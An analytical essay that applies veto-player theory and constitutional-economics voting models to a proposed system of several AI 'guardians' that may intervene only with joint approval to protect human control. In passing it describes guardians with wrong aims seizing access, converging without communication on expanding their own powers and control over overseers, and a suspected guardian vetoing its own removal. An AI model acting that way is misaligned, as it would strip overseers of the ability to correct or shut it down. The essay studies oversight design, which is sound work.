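# Veto-player theory and joint approval among AI guardian systems

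## Joint approval among AI guardians and the theory of veto players

Veto-player theory seeks to explain why some governments change their policies easily and others hardly at all. It holds that change becomes harder as more actors must consent to it, and as those actors want more different things. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory in the 1990s to compare presidencies, parliaments and party coalitions on the same terms. It also bears on an idea from AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. Under this idea, several independent AI systems would protect human control over collective decisions, but could intervene only when all of them agreed. Each system could therefore block the others from intervening. Nobody appears to have published a study that explicitly applies the theory to such systems, so any conclusion about them drawn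 from research on governments is an inference.

### The guardian proposal

A guardian is an AI system meant to protect human control over collective decisions, meaning what governments, firms and other large institutions do. The proposal calls for several guardians, built by different organisations with different designs and separate training runs. They have roughly equal ability so that none can overpower the others. Each guardian watches for threats to human control and monitors the other guardians.

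Suppose one guardian notices that an AI system managing a national power grid has begun to shut out its human operators. Before it may cut that system off, the guardian must send its evidence and a plan to the other guardians. They examine both, and the plan goes ahead only if every guardian consents. An action that stops or reverses a loss of human control is a protective intervention, and the requirement that every guardian consent to it is joint approval. A looser design would use a k-of-n rule, which requires consent from only k of the n guardians, such as four of five.

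An AI system strong enough to stop a dangerous AI system is itself dangerous if training has given it the wrong aims, and its builders may not find out in time. Joint approval addresses this risk by requiring every guardian to agree before any of them intervenes. One guardian with the wrong aims cannot do harm by intervening, because the sound guardians would refuse. All of them would have to go wrong in the same direction at once, and developing them separately should make that less likely. But a bad guardian can also block a rescue that all the others want, and so can one that is merely timid or mistaken.

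Rules for present-day models already lean towards caution about acting alone. Under the rules for Anthropic's Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a model should avoid drastic steps on its own initiative and should report broadly unsafe behaviour by other AI systems to the appropriate humans when those humans ask.

This proposal is related to older and newer ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a single guardian with surveillance and policing powers that keeps humanity safe from itself. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) instead proposes shared control. A blockchain would hold the technology for each new generation of artificial general intelligence, and several existing systems would have to reach a consensus before anyone could unlock it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026)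 formalizes the idea. Its running example is a company that replaces one unreliable AI agent with three, each in charge of some of the factories that must dump a pollutant into one lake or another. How the company divides the factories among the agents determines how much oversight they have of one another. Peer (k+1)-oversight defends against k colluding rogue agents, so "peer two-oversight" defends against one.

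Vetoes in this literature protect different things. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, suggests that perhaps some powerful systems should shut down only when all their human overseers agree, and others whenever any one overseer orders it. The first rule lets a single overseer keep the system running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with chips that enforce rules on their own use, considers the view that giving every approver a veto is a merit, because AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons for a binding institutional veto over AI from nuclear non-proliferation, ethics review of research and export controls. The vetoes in these last two papers stop a risky activity, whereas a guardian's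 veto under joint approval stops a protective action and lets the threat continue. Arguments that vetoes make AI safer therefore need further work before they can be applied to guardians.

### What the guardians would protect

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence through many small transfers of decisions and work to AI, without any coordinated bid for power. This threat is slower and harder to recognise than a sudden seizure of power by an AI system.

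They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, which creates a lasting incentive to keep people able and willing to take part. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' dependence on people weaken together. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion in favour of more AI. People might even become wealthier in absolute terms while losing influence over decisions,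 and growth figures would then mask that loss.

This argument is based more on incentives than on measurement, and one can doubt how fast or how far the process would go. It matters here because human control may already be shrinking when the guardians start work, and may keep shrinking while they deliberate, so they may have no fixed starting point.

### Veto players, status quo, winset and core

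Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor that must agree for a policy decision to be made. Under joint approval, every guardian is a veto player by this definition. In politics, a constitution creates some veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the President in the United States. Others arise from ordinary politics. When three parties govern in coalition and the majority needs all three, each is a veto player. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, called the first kind institutional and the second partisan. He claimed little originality for the basic idea, which he found in Madison, Montesquieu and Livy, and saw the value of his book in its synthesis.

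The status quo is the policy that stays in force if nothing new wins approval. Tsebelis wrote in 1995 that "default solution" would be a better term, since a failure to agree does not always leave the old policy in place. For parliaments the difference is usually small. His 2002 book cites a study by Herbert Doering of 541 bills in eighteen West European countries, in which the final vote was between the bill and the status quo in 73 per cent of cases. For guardians the difference may be large, because the threat that prompted the vote continues while they decide.

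The theory then represents preferences as distances. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and it likes other policies less the further they lie from that point. Tsebelis used the example of legislators who must set both a defence budget and a social security budget. Each legislator is indifferent between any two combinations of budgets equally far from their ideal point. If a circle centred on that point passes through the status quo, the legislator would accept any combination inside it in place of the status quo.

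Where the circles of all the veto players overlap lies the winset: the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. In symbols, with *s* for the status quo and *g* for a player's ideal point, that player accepts a proposal *x* when

|*x* − *g*| < |*s* − *g*|

and *x* belongs to the winset when this holds for all of them. (A player who finds *x* exactly as good as *s* counts here as a refusal.)

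Tsebelis measured how readily policy can change by the size of the winset, and gave four reasons for doing so. A larger winset means that more proposals can beat the status quo. It is also more likely to contain a proposal that meets any outside constraints. If changing policy takes effort, players will not pursue the changes in a small winset, because they would gain almost nothing from them. Even if change takes no effort, a small winset permits only small changes. He defined policy stability as the impossibility of significant departures from the status quo.

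The core is the set of policies that the veto players cannot unanimously agree to replace, which means policies whose winset is empty. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, credited a 1987 article by Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller with calculating the size of the core for two-dimensional policies. He preferred the winset because, he wrote, the core does not exist once policy has several dimensions. That problem applies to bodies that decide by majority. A core does exist where single actors must all consent, as in one of Tsebelis's own examples. If the House, the Senate and the President were three individuals, no status quo inside the triangle between their ideal points could be beaten, since every move away from it would take at least one of them further from their ideal point.

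### Three guardians on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much human control the rules in force protect. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes conditions of meaningful human control that such a scale could draw on: authority and accountability inside the organisation that builds or uses an AI system, independent oversight from outside it, and enough time to exercise either while intervention can still change the outcome. At 0, the rules secure none of these conditions for any important decision, and at 10 they secure all of them for every important decision. A single number is a crude summary of these conditions, but it is enough to show how the theory works.

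Three guardians have ideal levels of control of 2, 5 and 9. The guardian at 2 may judge that a high level of control would delay medicine or reduce output too much, so its low ideal level doesn't imply hostility to people.

If the status quo is 4, the guardian at 2 would accept only levels below 4, the guardian at 5 would accept levels between 4 and 6, and the guardian at 9 would accept any level above 4. No level satisfies all three, so the winset is empty and no change passes, even though two of the three guardians want more protection than people have.

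Now suppose the status quo is 1, so all three guardians want more protection. The guardian at 2 accepts levels between 1 and 3, because 3 is as far from its ideal as 1 is. The guardian at 5 accepts levels between 1 and 9, and the guardian at 9 accepts everything above 1. Only levels between 1 and 3 satisfy all three. A proposal to raise protection to 6 would reduce the distance from the policy to the guardian's ideal from four points to one for the guardian at 5, and from eight to three for the guardian at 9, but the guardian at 2 could block it with its veto alone.

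The same arithmetic gives a general rule for a single scale. If *L* is the lowest ideal level among the guardians and *H* the highest, the core runs from *L* to *H*. For a status quo *s* below *L*, the winset runs from *s* up to 2*L* − *s*. For a status quo above *H*, it runs from 2*H* − *s* up to *s*. At 9.5, for example, the three guardians would all accept a reduction to any level above 8.5. When protection is too low for everyone, the least demanding guardian alone decides how much the group can restore. The lower the status quo, the higher the level that guardian will accept. From a status quo of 0 the winset reaches up to 4, but from 1.9 it reaches only to 2.1.

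| Whose consent the rule requires | Core | What can replace a status quo of 1 | What can replace a status quo of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians at 2, 5 and 9 | 2 to 9 | Levels between 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| Guardians at 2 and 9 | 2 to 9 | Levels between 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| Guardians at 2 and 5 | 2 to 5 | Levels between 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| Guardians at 5 and 9 | 5 to 9 | Levels between 1 and 9 | Levels between 4 and 6 |
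| Any two of the three | 5 | Levels between 1 and 9 | Levels between 4 and 6 |

### Why number and distance matter, and when they do not

Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Tsebelis's reason is that the first *n* players also prefer any proposal that all *n* + 1 players prefer to the status quo. If a fourth guardian with an ideal level of 1.5 joins the three, the levels that can replace a status quo of 1 narrow from those between 1 and 3 to those between 1 and 2. If the fourth guardian's ideal level is 7, the range stays between 1 and 3.

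Distance has a similar effect. Tsebelis's second proposition holds that if one player stays put while another moves away from it along a straight line, the winset cannot grow. In the table's example, guardians at 5 and 9 can replace a status quo of 4 with anything up to 6. If the lower guardian moves from 5 to 2, the gap between them widens from four points to seven, and they can no longer agree on any replacement.

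Two guardians that are close together can sometimes agree on less than two that are far apart. From a status quo of 1, guardians at 2 and 3 can go no higher than 3, while guardians at 5 and 9 can go almost to 9. Distance alone shows which pair can agree on more only when the wider pair's range of positions contains the narrower pair's. Tsebelis warned in 2002 that the number of veto players alone can mislead, and advised looking at their positions relative to one another. He also noted that his conditions for stability are sufficient but not necessary. Many veto players with large distances between them will produce stability, whereas a small number may or may not produce change.

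Counting veto players misleads mainly because of absorption, which occurs when an added veto player changes nothing because its position lies among those of the others. For example, removing the guardian at 5, as in the second row of the table, leaves the results at 1 and at 4 unchanged. Tsebelis's favourite illustration is the French presidency. The President's power to refuse a government ordinance makes no difference when he comes from the same camp as the parliamentary majority. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to bring the same measures to parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

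Tsebelis proved the rule by contradiction. Suppose the other veto players all prefer some proposal *x* to the status quo, while the player who stands among them prefers the status quo. A line through the midpoint between *x* and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the players who are nearer to *x* and prefer it from those who prefer the status quo. The others must therefore all be on one side of the line and this player on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the player stands among them. On the guardians' scale, which has only one dimension, the line reduces to a point. If someone proposes to move from 1 to 2.5, that point is 1.75. The guardians at 2 and 9 are both above it, so a guardian at 5 must be above it too and also prefer the proposal.

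The proof holds in any number of dimensions, but the condition that a guardian lie "among the others" becomes harder to satisfy as dimensions are added. Suppose the guardians also care about how much surveillance their protection involves, measured from today's level. The guardians at 2 and 9 are content with today's surveillance, while the one at 5 wants three points more. The status quo is a control level of 1 with today's surveillance, and the proposal is to raise control to 1.6 and cut surveillance by 0.7. By Pythagoras, the proposal reduces the distance from about 1 to 0.81 for the guardian at 2 and from 8 to about 7.43 for the guardian at 9, so both agree. The distance for the guardian at 5 rises from 5 to about 5.02, so it refuses. A guardian that seems superfluous when only views on human control are compared can therefore block a change when a second concern is included.

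In this model, adding an absorbed guardian makes agreement no harder, but it also adds no safety, because the guardian never refuses a proposal that all the others accept. It could still be useful if it noticed factual errors that the others had missed, but the model doesn't include such errors. As Ganghof and Schulze point out in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, the pure theory assumes that all players have complete information. The guardians at 2, 5 and 9 disagree about how much control is right, but they agree about whether the power grid is under attack.

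Much of veto-player theory also depends on assuming that players give every dimension of policy equal importance and make no side payments, as Ganghof (2003) notes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. Without these assumptions, he argued, almost nothing general follows, because even many veto players can agree easily if each cares about a different matter. Guardians able to trade, with one giving way on surveillance in return for support on elections, might reach agreements that the theory's spatial model rules out. Ganghof also warned of circularity, because researchers cannot observe preferences directly and have to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. Builders of guardians might do slightly better here than researchers who study parties, since they could put test cases to a guardian before deploying it, although this helps only if the guardian later acts as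 it answered.

### What a qualified majority changes

Under a k-of-n rule with *k* smaller than *n*, no single guardian is a veto player, because the others can proceed without it. The group as a whole becomes one collective veto player. The last row of the table shows the case where any two of the three guardians can approve a change. The guardians at 5 and 9 can then raise protection from 4 to just under 6, and from 1 to just under 9, without the approval of the guardian at 2.

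A qualified majority is any requirement between a bare majority and unanimity. Tsebelis showed that the winset shrinks as the threshold rises and can disappear, whereas under simple majority it is almost never empty when policies have more than one dimension. With five guardians at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and a status quo of 1, unanimity allows a rise to just under 3, a four-of-five rule to just under 5, and a three-of-five rule to just under 9. With a status quo of 4, only the three-of-five rule permits any change. Relaxing unanimity by one guardian therefore doubles the range of possible change in the first case but has no effect in the second.

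Tsebelis's real-life example is the European Union. The Council of Ministers had an informal understanding that decisions required unanimity, which made every member government a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits the theory, but a single episode cannot show how much of the change was due to the voting rule.

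The threshold in force is often higher than the one on paper. In the United States Senate a simple majority passes a bill, but ending a filibuster takes three-fifths, so any important bill really needs 60 votes out of 100. Absences also raise the threshold when a rule demands an absolute majority of all members. Tsebelis calculated that two-thirds of those present must agree if a quarter of the members are absent, three-quarters if a third are absent, and all of them if half are absent. A member who votes against everything has a similar effect. In a parliament of six equal parties where four votes carry a bill, if one party always refuses, four of the other five must agree.

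For guardians, this suggests that designers should work out how a rule changes when a guardian drops out. A two-of-three rule requires both remaining guardians to agree if one is offline, and a four-of-five rule requires all four others to agree if one refuses everything. Joint approval requires every guardian to agree from the start, so a single failure halts every intervention if the rule counts an absent guardian as a refusal.

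A guardian may itself be a committee, such as several models that vote on a common answer. Tsebelis's theory covers this case with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of the group's members on each side, counting members on the line as part of both sides. The yolk is small when members have similar preferences. If the status quo lies at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, and the yolk has radius *r*, then everything a majority could prefer to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A single actor at the centre would accept only what lies within *d*. The limit is 2*r* larger for a group because different majorities can form within it.

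The theory's third proposition, on internal cohesion, holds that a divided veto player leaves more room for change than a united one. Tsebelis used it to explain why Congress could not pass President Clinton's large health-care plan but managed small reforms afterwards. The status quo lay inside the triangle formed by the positions of the House, Senate and President, but the two chambers are collective players, and their internal divisions left room for small changes. The formula sets an outer limit and does not guarantee that any change can pass. The proposition implies that a guardian built as a voting committee could be somewhat more open to change than one with a single fixed view, whether or not its builders intended this.

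### What the agenda setter gains

The winset contains the policies that could pass. Predicting which one will pass requires knowing the agenda setter, the actor who chooses which proposal the others accept or reject. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) likewise bases general expectations about policy stability on the number and divergence of veto players, but says that predicting the policy itself requires knowing the order of moves.

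An agenda setter proposes the point in the winset that it likes best. With guardians at 2, 5 and 9 and a status quo of 1, the winset lies between 1 and 3. The guardian at 2 would propose 2, its ideal point, while either of the others would propose just under 3, so the choice of proposer changes the outcome by about one point. If only the guardians at 5 and 9 were involved, the first would propose 5 and the second just under 9, a difference of nearly four points. With all three guardians and a status quo of 4, it doesn't matter who proposes, because no proposal can pass. Tsebelis makes the general claim that the more stable policy is, the less it matters who sets the agenda.

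Agenda power often belongs to a different actor than official titles suggest. On Tsebelis's reading, the legislature in a presidential system has the advantage in lawmaking because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or refuse. In a parliamentary system, the government writes the bill and so has the advantage over parliament. Tsebelis quotes a passage from Livy about the tribunes of the Roman plebs, who had a veto but no executive authority, and therefore never had an equal share in government. Guardians could end up in the same position. If a company or a ministry drafts the interventions and the guardians only approve or refuse, the drafter will choose the measure it prefers from all those the guardians would tolerate. If the guardians draft their own, it matters which of them goes first, and a fixed order would favour the same guardian every time.

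In his 2000 article, Tsebelis also left the players' impatience out of the model, although he and Jeannette Money had found that it affects real legislatures. The British House of Lords, for example, has no veto but has killed bills by delaying them until an election. Guardians facing a threat that grows by the hour would have a much stronger reason to take delay into account than legislators do.

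### Stable policies and stable results

Tsebelis called his position agnostic and tried to keep his theory free of the judgement carried by words such as "gridlock" and "stability". He argued that whether people want institutions that can change the status quo quickly depends on whether they dislike it. He thought this was close to a tautology and was surprised how often others overlooked it. The ability to act is valuable under a regime like apartheid South Africa, or when an outside shock upsets something that was going well, but the inability to act is valuable when someone wants to remove established civil rights. He did not think an institution could offer both at once in the same field. Designers have to choose, or else give different fields different rules, as the United States did when it handed monetary policy to an independent agency instead of leaving it to the House, the Senate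 and the President together.

The theory therefore gives no general reason for or against joint approval. A wide core protects a level of human control that people are happy with when the main worry is that an AI system will tamper with it, but it also locks in a level that is too low. Tsebelis added in 1995 that decisiveness is necessary when the default is worse than the old policy. This is close to the situation of a guardian system that fails to agree while an attack is in progress.

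In veto-player theory, policy stability means that a rule stays the same, even if its effects change. Public debt is an example. Economists had argued that many veto players cause budget deficits. Tsebelis replied that they cause inertia, so a country with many veto players keeps running the deficits it is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Italy's policy is therefore stable even as its debt grows. Tsebelis also argued that stable policy can cause instability elsewhere. In his account, governments that cannot respond to shocks fall sooner, presidential regimes that cannot respond may give way to military rule, and judges and officials make the decisions that legislators cannot.

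Human control can disappear while every rule meant to protect it stays in place. Suppose a rule requires a person to sign off on every large loan a bank makes. The guardians never amend it, and the status quo stays at 4 on the scale of protected control for twenty years. Meanwhile, AI systems come to prepare all the files, the files grow longer, and the person signs several hundred a day without reading them. *The Veto Variable* describes the end point of such a process as a veto that survives in form but that nobody can exercise in force. Students of institutions call this process drift when some of the veto players welcome the change.

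## The case for requiring every guardian's consent

Supporters of joint approval can accept that some drift will go uncorrected, because they are more worried about a guardian with the wrong aims. A guardian that can cut a dangerous AI system off from the power grid could use the same access to cut off the grid's human operators. They therefore think no guardian should be able to act alone, however trustworthy it seems, even if waiting for every guardian's consent causes delays.

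### Guardians that monitor one another

The argument borrows from constitutional government. Constitutions divide power on the assumption that officials make mistakes, respond to bad incentives and change in office, even though dividing power slows government. Having guardians monitor one another would apply the same reasoning to AI.

Under majority rule, more than half of the guardians would have to settle on the same harmful plan, hide it from the rest, cooperate for a long time and avoid raising an alarm at any step. Joint approval raises the requirement to all of them. Suppose each of five guardians has a one-in-ten chance of having the wrong aims, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one has the wrong aims, which matters if any guardian may act alone, is about 41 per cent. The chance that at least three do, enough for a majority, is about 0.9 per cent, and the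 chance that all five do is one in 100,000.

This calculation depends heavily on the guardians failing independently. If a shared flaw had even a 2 per cent chance of corrupting all five at once, the risk would be about two thousand times higher than one in 100,000. Training the guardians separately might not prevent a shared failure, because influence, survival and control over one's overseers are useful for almost any goal, and guardians with quite different aims could all seek them. They might not need to communicate, since each could approve measures that expand the guardians' powers, expecting the others to see the same advantage.

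Supporters of mutual monitoring concede other weaknesses. People would have to settle disputes among the guardians, and a very capable guardian could overwhelm those people with complicated evidence or frame the choice to suit itself. Guardians able to shut one another down might also act on false alarms or strike first in self-defence. Joint approval reduces this last danger, since no guardian may shut down another alone. But a guardian under suspicion can veto its own removal if it keeps its vote.

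### The two costs of a voting rule

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to weigh the harm a voting rule prevents against the trouble it causes. They asked which rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. That person faces external costs, which come from what others do against their interests, and decision-making costs, which come from taking part in the decisions.

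In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock drew a curve for each cost against *k*, the number of people in a group of *n* who must agree. When *k* is 1, any single member can order the whole group to act. If any resident can have their own street repaired at the taxpayers' expense, residents will order far more repairs than the town needs. A single commissioner in charge of all repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. By the same reasoning, five guardians that may each act alone could be more dangerous than one guardian. The external cost, *C*(*k*), falls as *k* rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to being harmed.

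The decision-making cost, *D*(*k*), rises with *k*, and steeply near unanimity. When a few votes are enough, a member who asks too much for their vote gains little, because the others can turn to someone else. But if everyone must agree, no one else's consent can replace a member's own, so each member can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock thought this cost might approach infinity in large groups, counting the bargains that people never make.

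The best rule is the one with the lowest total, *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). Since *C*(*n*) is zero, unanimity is the cheapest rule when, for every smaller *k*,

*C*(*k*) > *D*(*n*) − *D*(*k*)

Requiring every guardian's consent is better than a looser rule when the harm people would suffer under the looser rule exceeds the extra effort and delay of getting everyone to agree. Suppose a four-of-five rule would allow wrongful interventions with an expected harm of 10. Unanimity is better if getting the fifth guardian's consent adds 6 in effort and delay, but worse if it adds 15.

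The condition holds when deciding takes almost no time or effort, or when the possible harm stays high until nearly everyone must agree, as Buchanan and Tullock explained in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*. The second case covers decisions that alter people's basic rights or property. For example, a town may need near-consensus among neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot of land. An intervention that takes over a country's communications or overrides its elected officials would belong in this category. *The Costs of Decision-Making* observes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding count. A single guardian could likewise decide with little effort, but no other guardian could block a harmful intervention.

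Buchanan and Tullock's model needs some changes to apply to guardians, because it assumes that the voters are the people a decision might harm. Under that assumption, requiring unanimity brings the external cost to zero. Guardians, however, vote on behalf of people who have no veto of their own. Even when all the guardians agree, they may all be wrong, so the external cost to those people stays above zero. A flaw that the guardians share raises this cost at every voting threshold and reduces the protection gained by requiring the last vote.

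The model also relies on compensation. Buchanan and Tullock used the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If clean air is worth more to the residents than a filter costs, they can pay for the filter, and everyone will consent. With free bargaining, unanimity need not block any change whose gains exceed its losses. It is unclear what could compensate a guardian. On the 0-to-10 scale of protected human control, the guardian at 2 blocks any rise from 4, and the guardians at 5 and 9 may have nothing it wants. If they do, the guardian at 2 has a reason to exaggerate its objections. A small group makes agreement easier but does not remove this incentive.

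Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose different voting rules for different kinds of decision, rather than unanimity for all of them, with stricter rules where the possible damage is greater. They noted that if laws must treat everyone alike, people have less to fear from any given voting rule and can accept a looser one. This suggests that limits on the length, scope or force of an intervention could partly replace the need for every guardian's consent. The case for joint approval is therefore strongest for drastic interventions and weaker for a brief pause that people can easily reverse.

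### Rules that others can rely on

A rule that is hard to change also helps people who must plan around it. A hospital that wants an AI system to manage its beds needs to know under what conditions a guardian might shut that system down. If any one guardian could change those conditions, the hospital would have to prepare for the least predictable guardian. Requiring every guardian's consent lets the hospital reasonably expect the conditions to last. Economists call this a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can see is hard to break.

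Governments might accept guardians for the same reason. A state would have less to fear from guardians built in rival countries if none of them could act against it without the consent of a guardian it trusted. Requiring unanimous signatures on the rules that AI chips enforce would offer similar reassurance. But a veto also makes rescue less certain, so joint approval reassures people who fear the guardians more than it reassures people who depend on them.

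A commitment is credible only if the rule behind it is hard to abandon. Hirsch and Shotts (2025) note in *Veto Players and Policy Development* that research on why decision-makers might want procedural limits often doesn't explain what would stop them from dropping those limits when it suits them. The United States Senate's standing rules require a two-thirds majority to end debate on a rule change, yet a simple majority used a procedural manoeuvre known as the "nuclear option" to abolish filibusters against Supreme Court nominees. Limits can still last if changing them is slow or burdensome, or if members fear that breaking one will lead others to abandon the rest.

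Joint approval would have to cover retraining and replacing guardians, as well as changes to the approval rule itself. A company that can quietly retrain its own guardian can change that guardian's vote without altering any rule. If it could retrain all the guardians, the vetoes would protect nobody.

### A computed model of the presidential veto

In *Dynamics of the Presidential Veto*, Duggan, Kalandrakis and Manjunath (2008) used a computer model to examine whether vetoes make policy steadier and whether voters benefit. The model has a president and a legislature of five members from two parties. Policy has a left-right dimension and a second dimension on which the parties do not systematically differ. In each four-year period, a randomly chosen member of the majority party proposes a policy. If the proposal fails, the old policy stays in force. The resulting policy becomes the starting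 point for the next period, and all the politicians take this into account.

In the model used by Duggan and colleagues, control of the legislature and the presidency changes at random, with probabilities estimated from American elections between 1944 and 2004. Typical legislators have ideal points at −1 and 1 on the left-right dimension. The presidents are at −0.5 and 0.5, because the model assumes that national elections favour more moderate candidates. Duggan and colleagues then measured the long-run welfare of a voter at the centre, who loses more the further policy is from that point.

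| Rule for passing a policy | Average change in policy per period | Centrist voter's long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five legislators, no veto | 1.03 | −1.09 |
| Three legislators and the president, or four legislators without the president | 0.71 | −0.59 |
| Three legislators and the president, no override | 0.63 | −0.53 |

The stronger the veto, the less policy moved and the better off the voter was. (The abstract reverses the ranking of the rules, but the results and conclusion agree with the table.) Under the middle rule, which is modeled on the American constitution, gridlock and welfare were both highest when the president faced a bare legislative majority of the other party. Policy then moved by 0.61 per period, and welfare was −0.47. When the president's own party held the bare majority, policy moved by 0.79 and welfare was −0.62.

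Welfare rose because the veto kept each party from pulling policy far to its own side while in power. Without a veto, policy swung more widely around the centre. Such swings hurt a voter for whom a policy twice as far from their preferred one is more than twice as bad. Guardians that blocked one another's more ambitious plans might protect people from similar swings.

The comparison with guardians is weaker in other respects. The presidents in the model are more moderate than the legislators they restrain, whereas joint approval gives a veto to every guardian, including the most extreme. Duggan and colleagues also considered whether a stronger veto would encourage extreme policies, because a party could rely on its own president to protect them afterwards. They found that it did not, and explained that a president was too likely to lose office for the strategy to work. Guardians do not stand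 for election, so a policy that suits one guardian could be protected for as long as that guardian remains in place.

In the model, the passage of time is also almost harmless. Between periods, policy shifts by a small random amount that on average brings it slightly closer to the centre, where the voter wants it. If human control instead shrinks a little each period, gridlock lets the losses accumulate. The computation therefore supports vetoes as protection against swings in policy, but doesn't test them against steady decline.

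### Vetoes and the quality of proposals

Vetoes may also affect how carefully people prepare proposals in the first place. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, two developers with opposing views decide how much effort to put into new policies. Each policy has a position on a scale and a quality that everyone values, such as low cost or competent administration. An actor with ideal point *x* values a policy at position *y* with quality *q* at

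*q* − (*x* − *y*)²

Each unit of quality takes its developer more than two units of effort, so developers add quality only to get their policies adopted. A centrist decision-maker chooses a policy, and a veto player on either side can reject it. If either does, the status quo, which has zero quality, stays in place.

With guardians at 2, 5 and 9 and a status quo of 4, the basic theory predicts that the guardian at 2 would reject any rise in protected control, because only position matters. In this model, a developer can win that guardian's consent with quality. Suppose a single developer wants a level of 10, each unit of quality takes three units of effort, and the guardian at 5 is the decision-maker. By Hirsch and Shotts's formula, the developer would propose raising the level to about 4.7 with a quality of about 3.1, just enough to satisfy the guardian at 2. The guardian at 5 would value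 the result at 3, compared with −1 for the status quo.

Without vetoes, the guardian at 5 could adopt its own ideal level at zero quality, an outcome it values at 0. The developer would only have to match that value, so the guardian at 5 would end up with 0 instead of 3. The guardian at 5 therefore benefits from the veto held by the guardian at 2. But if the guardian at 2 stood at 1 instead, the developer would have to give up more to win that guardian's consent than it could gain, and the status quo would remain.

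When two developers compete, the effect of vetoes depends on how extreme the veto players are and where the status quo lies. Moderate veto players reduce the effort put into good proposals, because each developer has less to gain from winning and less to fear from the other's success. Somewhat extreme veto players can increase that effort when the status quo is far from the centre. A developer who strongly dislikes the status quo then works hard enough to satisfy the veto player on the opposite side, and the other developer often stays out. If the veto players are highly extreme, both developers give up. The centrist is better off without vetoes when the veto players or the status quo are sufficiently moderate. If a unit of quality takes more than about 3.7 units of effort, very extreme veto players also hurt the centrist wherever the status quo lies.

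Hirsch and Shotts see a similar progression in the Senate since the 1970s. The senators whose votes decide whether a filibuster ends have moved further apart. Over the same period, lawmaking went from both parties drafting serious proposals to the majority drafting while the minority obstructed, and then to frequent deadlock. This history fits the model, but polarization could have caused much of it in other ways.

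For guardians, quality could mean stronger evidence, a narrower intervention or a tested plan for returning control to people. A guardian that expects sceptical colleagues to examine its plan has a reason to improve it. This is an inference from the model, and it depends on the sceptics valuing the same improvements. Hirsch and Shotts stress that the developer, the decision-maker and the opposing veto player must agree on at least some aspect of quality. Better evidence may persuade a cautious guardian, but not one that wants the threat to succeed. The model also doesn't include time. Its status quo stays fixed while developers work, so preparing a plan carefully takes effort but never makes it too late.

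### Whether doing nothing is safe

The main objection is that joint approval treats inaction as the safe choice. A guardian that refuses to act against a real threat may do as much harm as one that acts against an imaginary threat. The economist Anthony Downs made a related argument for majority rule, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*. He argued that when people disagree and action cannot wait for unanimity, it is better for more voters to tell fewer what to do than the reverse. Any stricter rule gives each member of a blocking minority more weight than each member of the majority.

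Buchanan and Tullock counted a failure to act together as a loss whenever joint action would have brought a benefit, so their method does not assume that inaction is safe. The case for joint approval must therefore count both the rescues and the wrongful interventions that it prevents.

Defenders can reply that a wrongful intervention may be irreversible. Suppose a guardian wrongly concludes that a rogue AI system has taken over a government, and seizes the government's communications to stop the takeover. The guardian would then control the channels through which people might discover the mistake and organise to correct it. If the other guardians instead blocked action against a real takeover, people might still have time to discover it and respond.

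The force of this reply depends on the size of the two losses. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *W* the loss from a wrongful intervention and *L* the loss from failing to stop a real threat. If an intervention would succeed against a real threat, acting has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a wrongful intervention would be nine times as bad as a missed one, guardians should act only when they are more than 90 per cent sure that intervention is warranted. If the two would be equally bad, they need only be more than 50 per cent sure. Requiring joint approval can make the group more cautious, but it does not set a specific threshold. How much caution it adds depends on how each guardian judges evidence and how often each raises false alarms.

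Waiting is most attractive when more evidence will arrive soon and people can still repair the damage done in the meantime. An attack that disables the means of repair removes that advantage, because mistakenly waiting and mistakenly acting are then both irreversible. A gradual loss of control can have the same effect if people lose the skills, institutions or bargaining power they would need to regain it.

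## The case that joint consent lets human control erode

Opponents of joint approval can point out that a veto cannot stop that gradual loss. A guardian that is content with the loss can let it continue by refusing any proposal to stop it, without having to propose anything or persuade anyone.

### Changing a policy by blocking its repair

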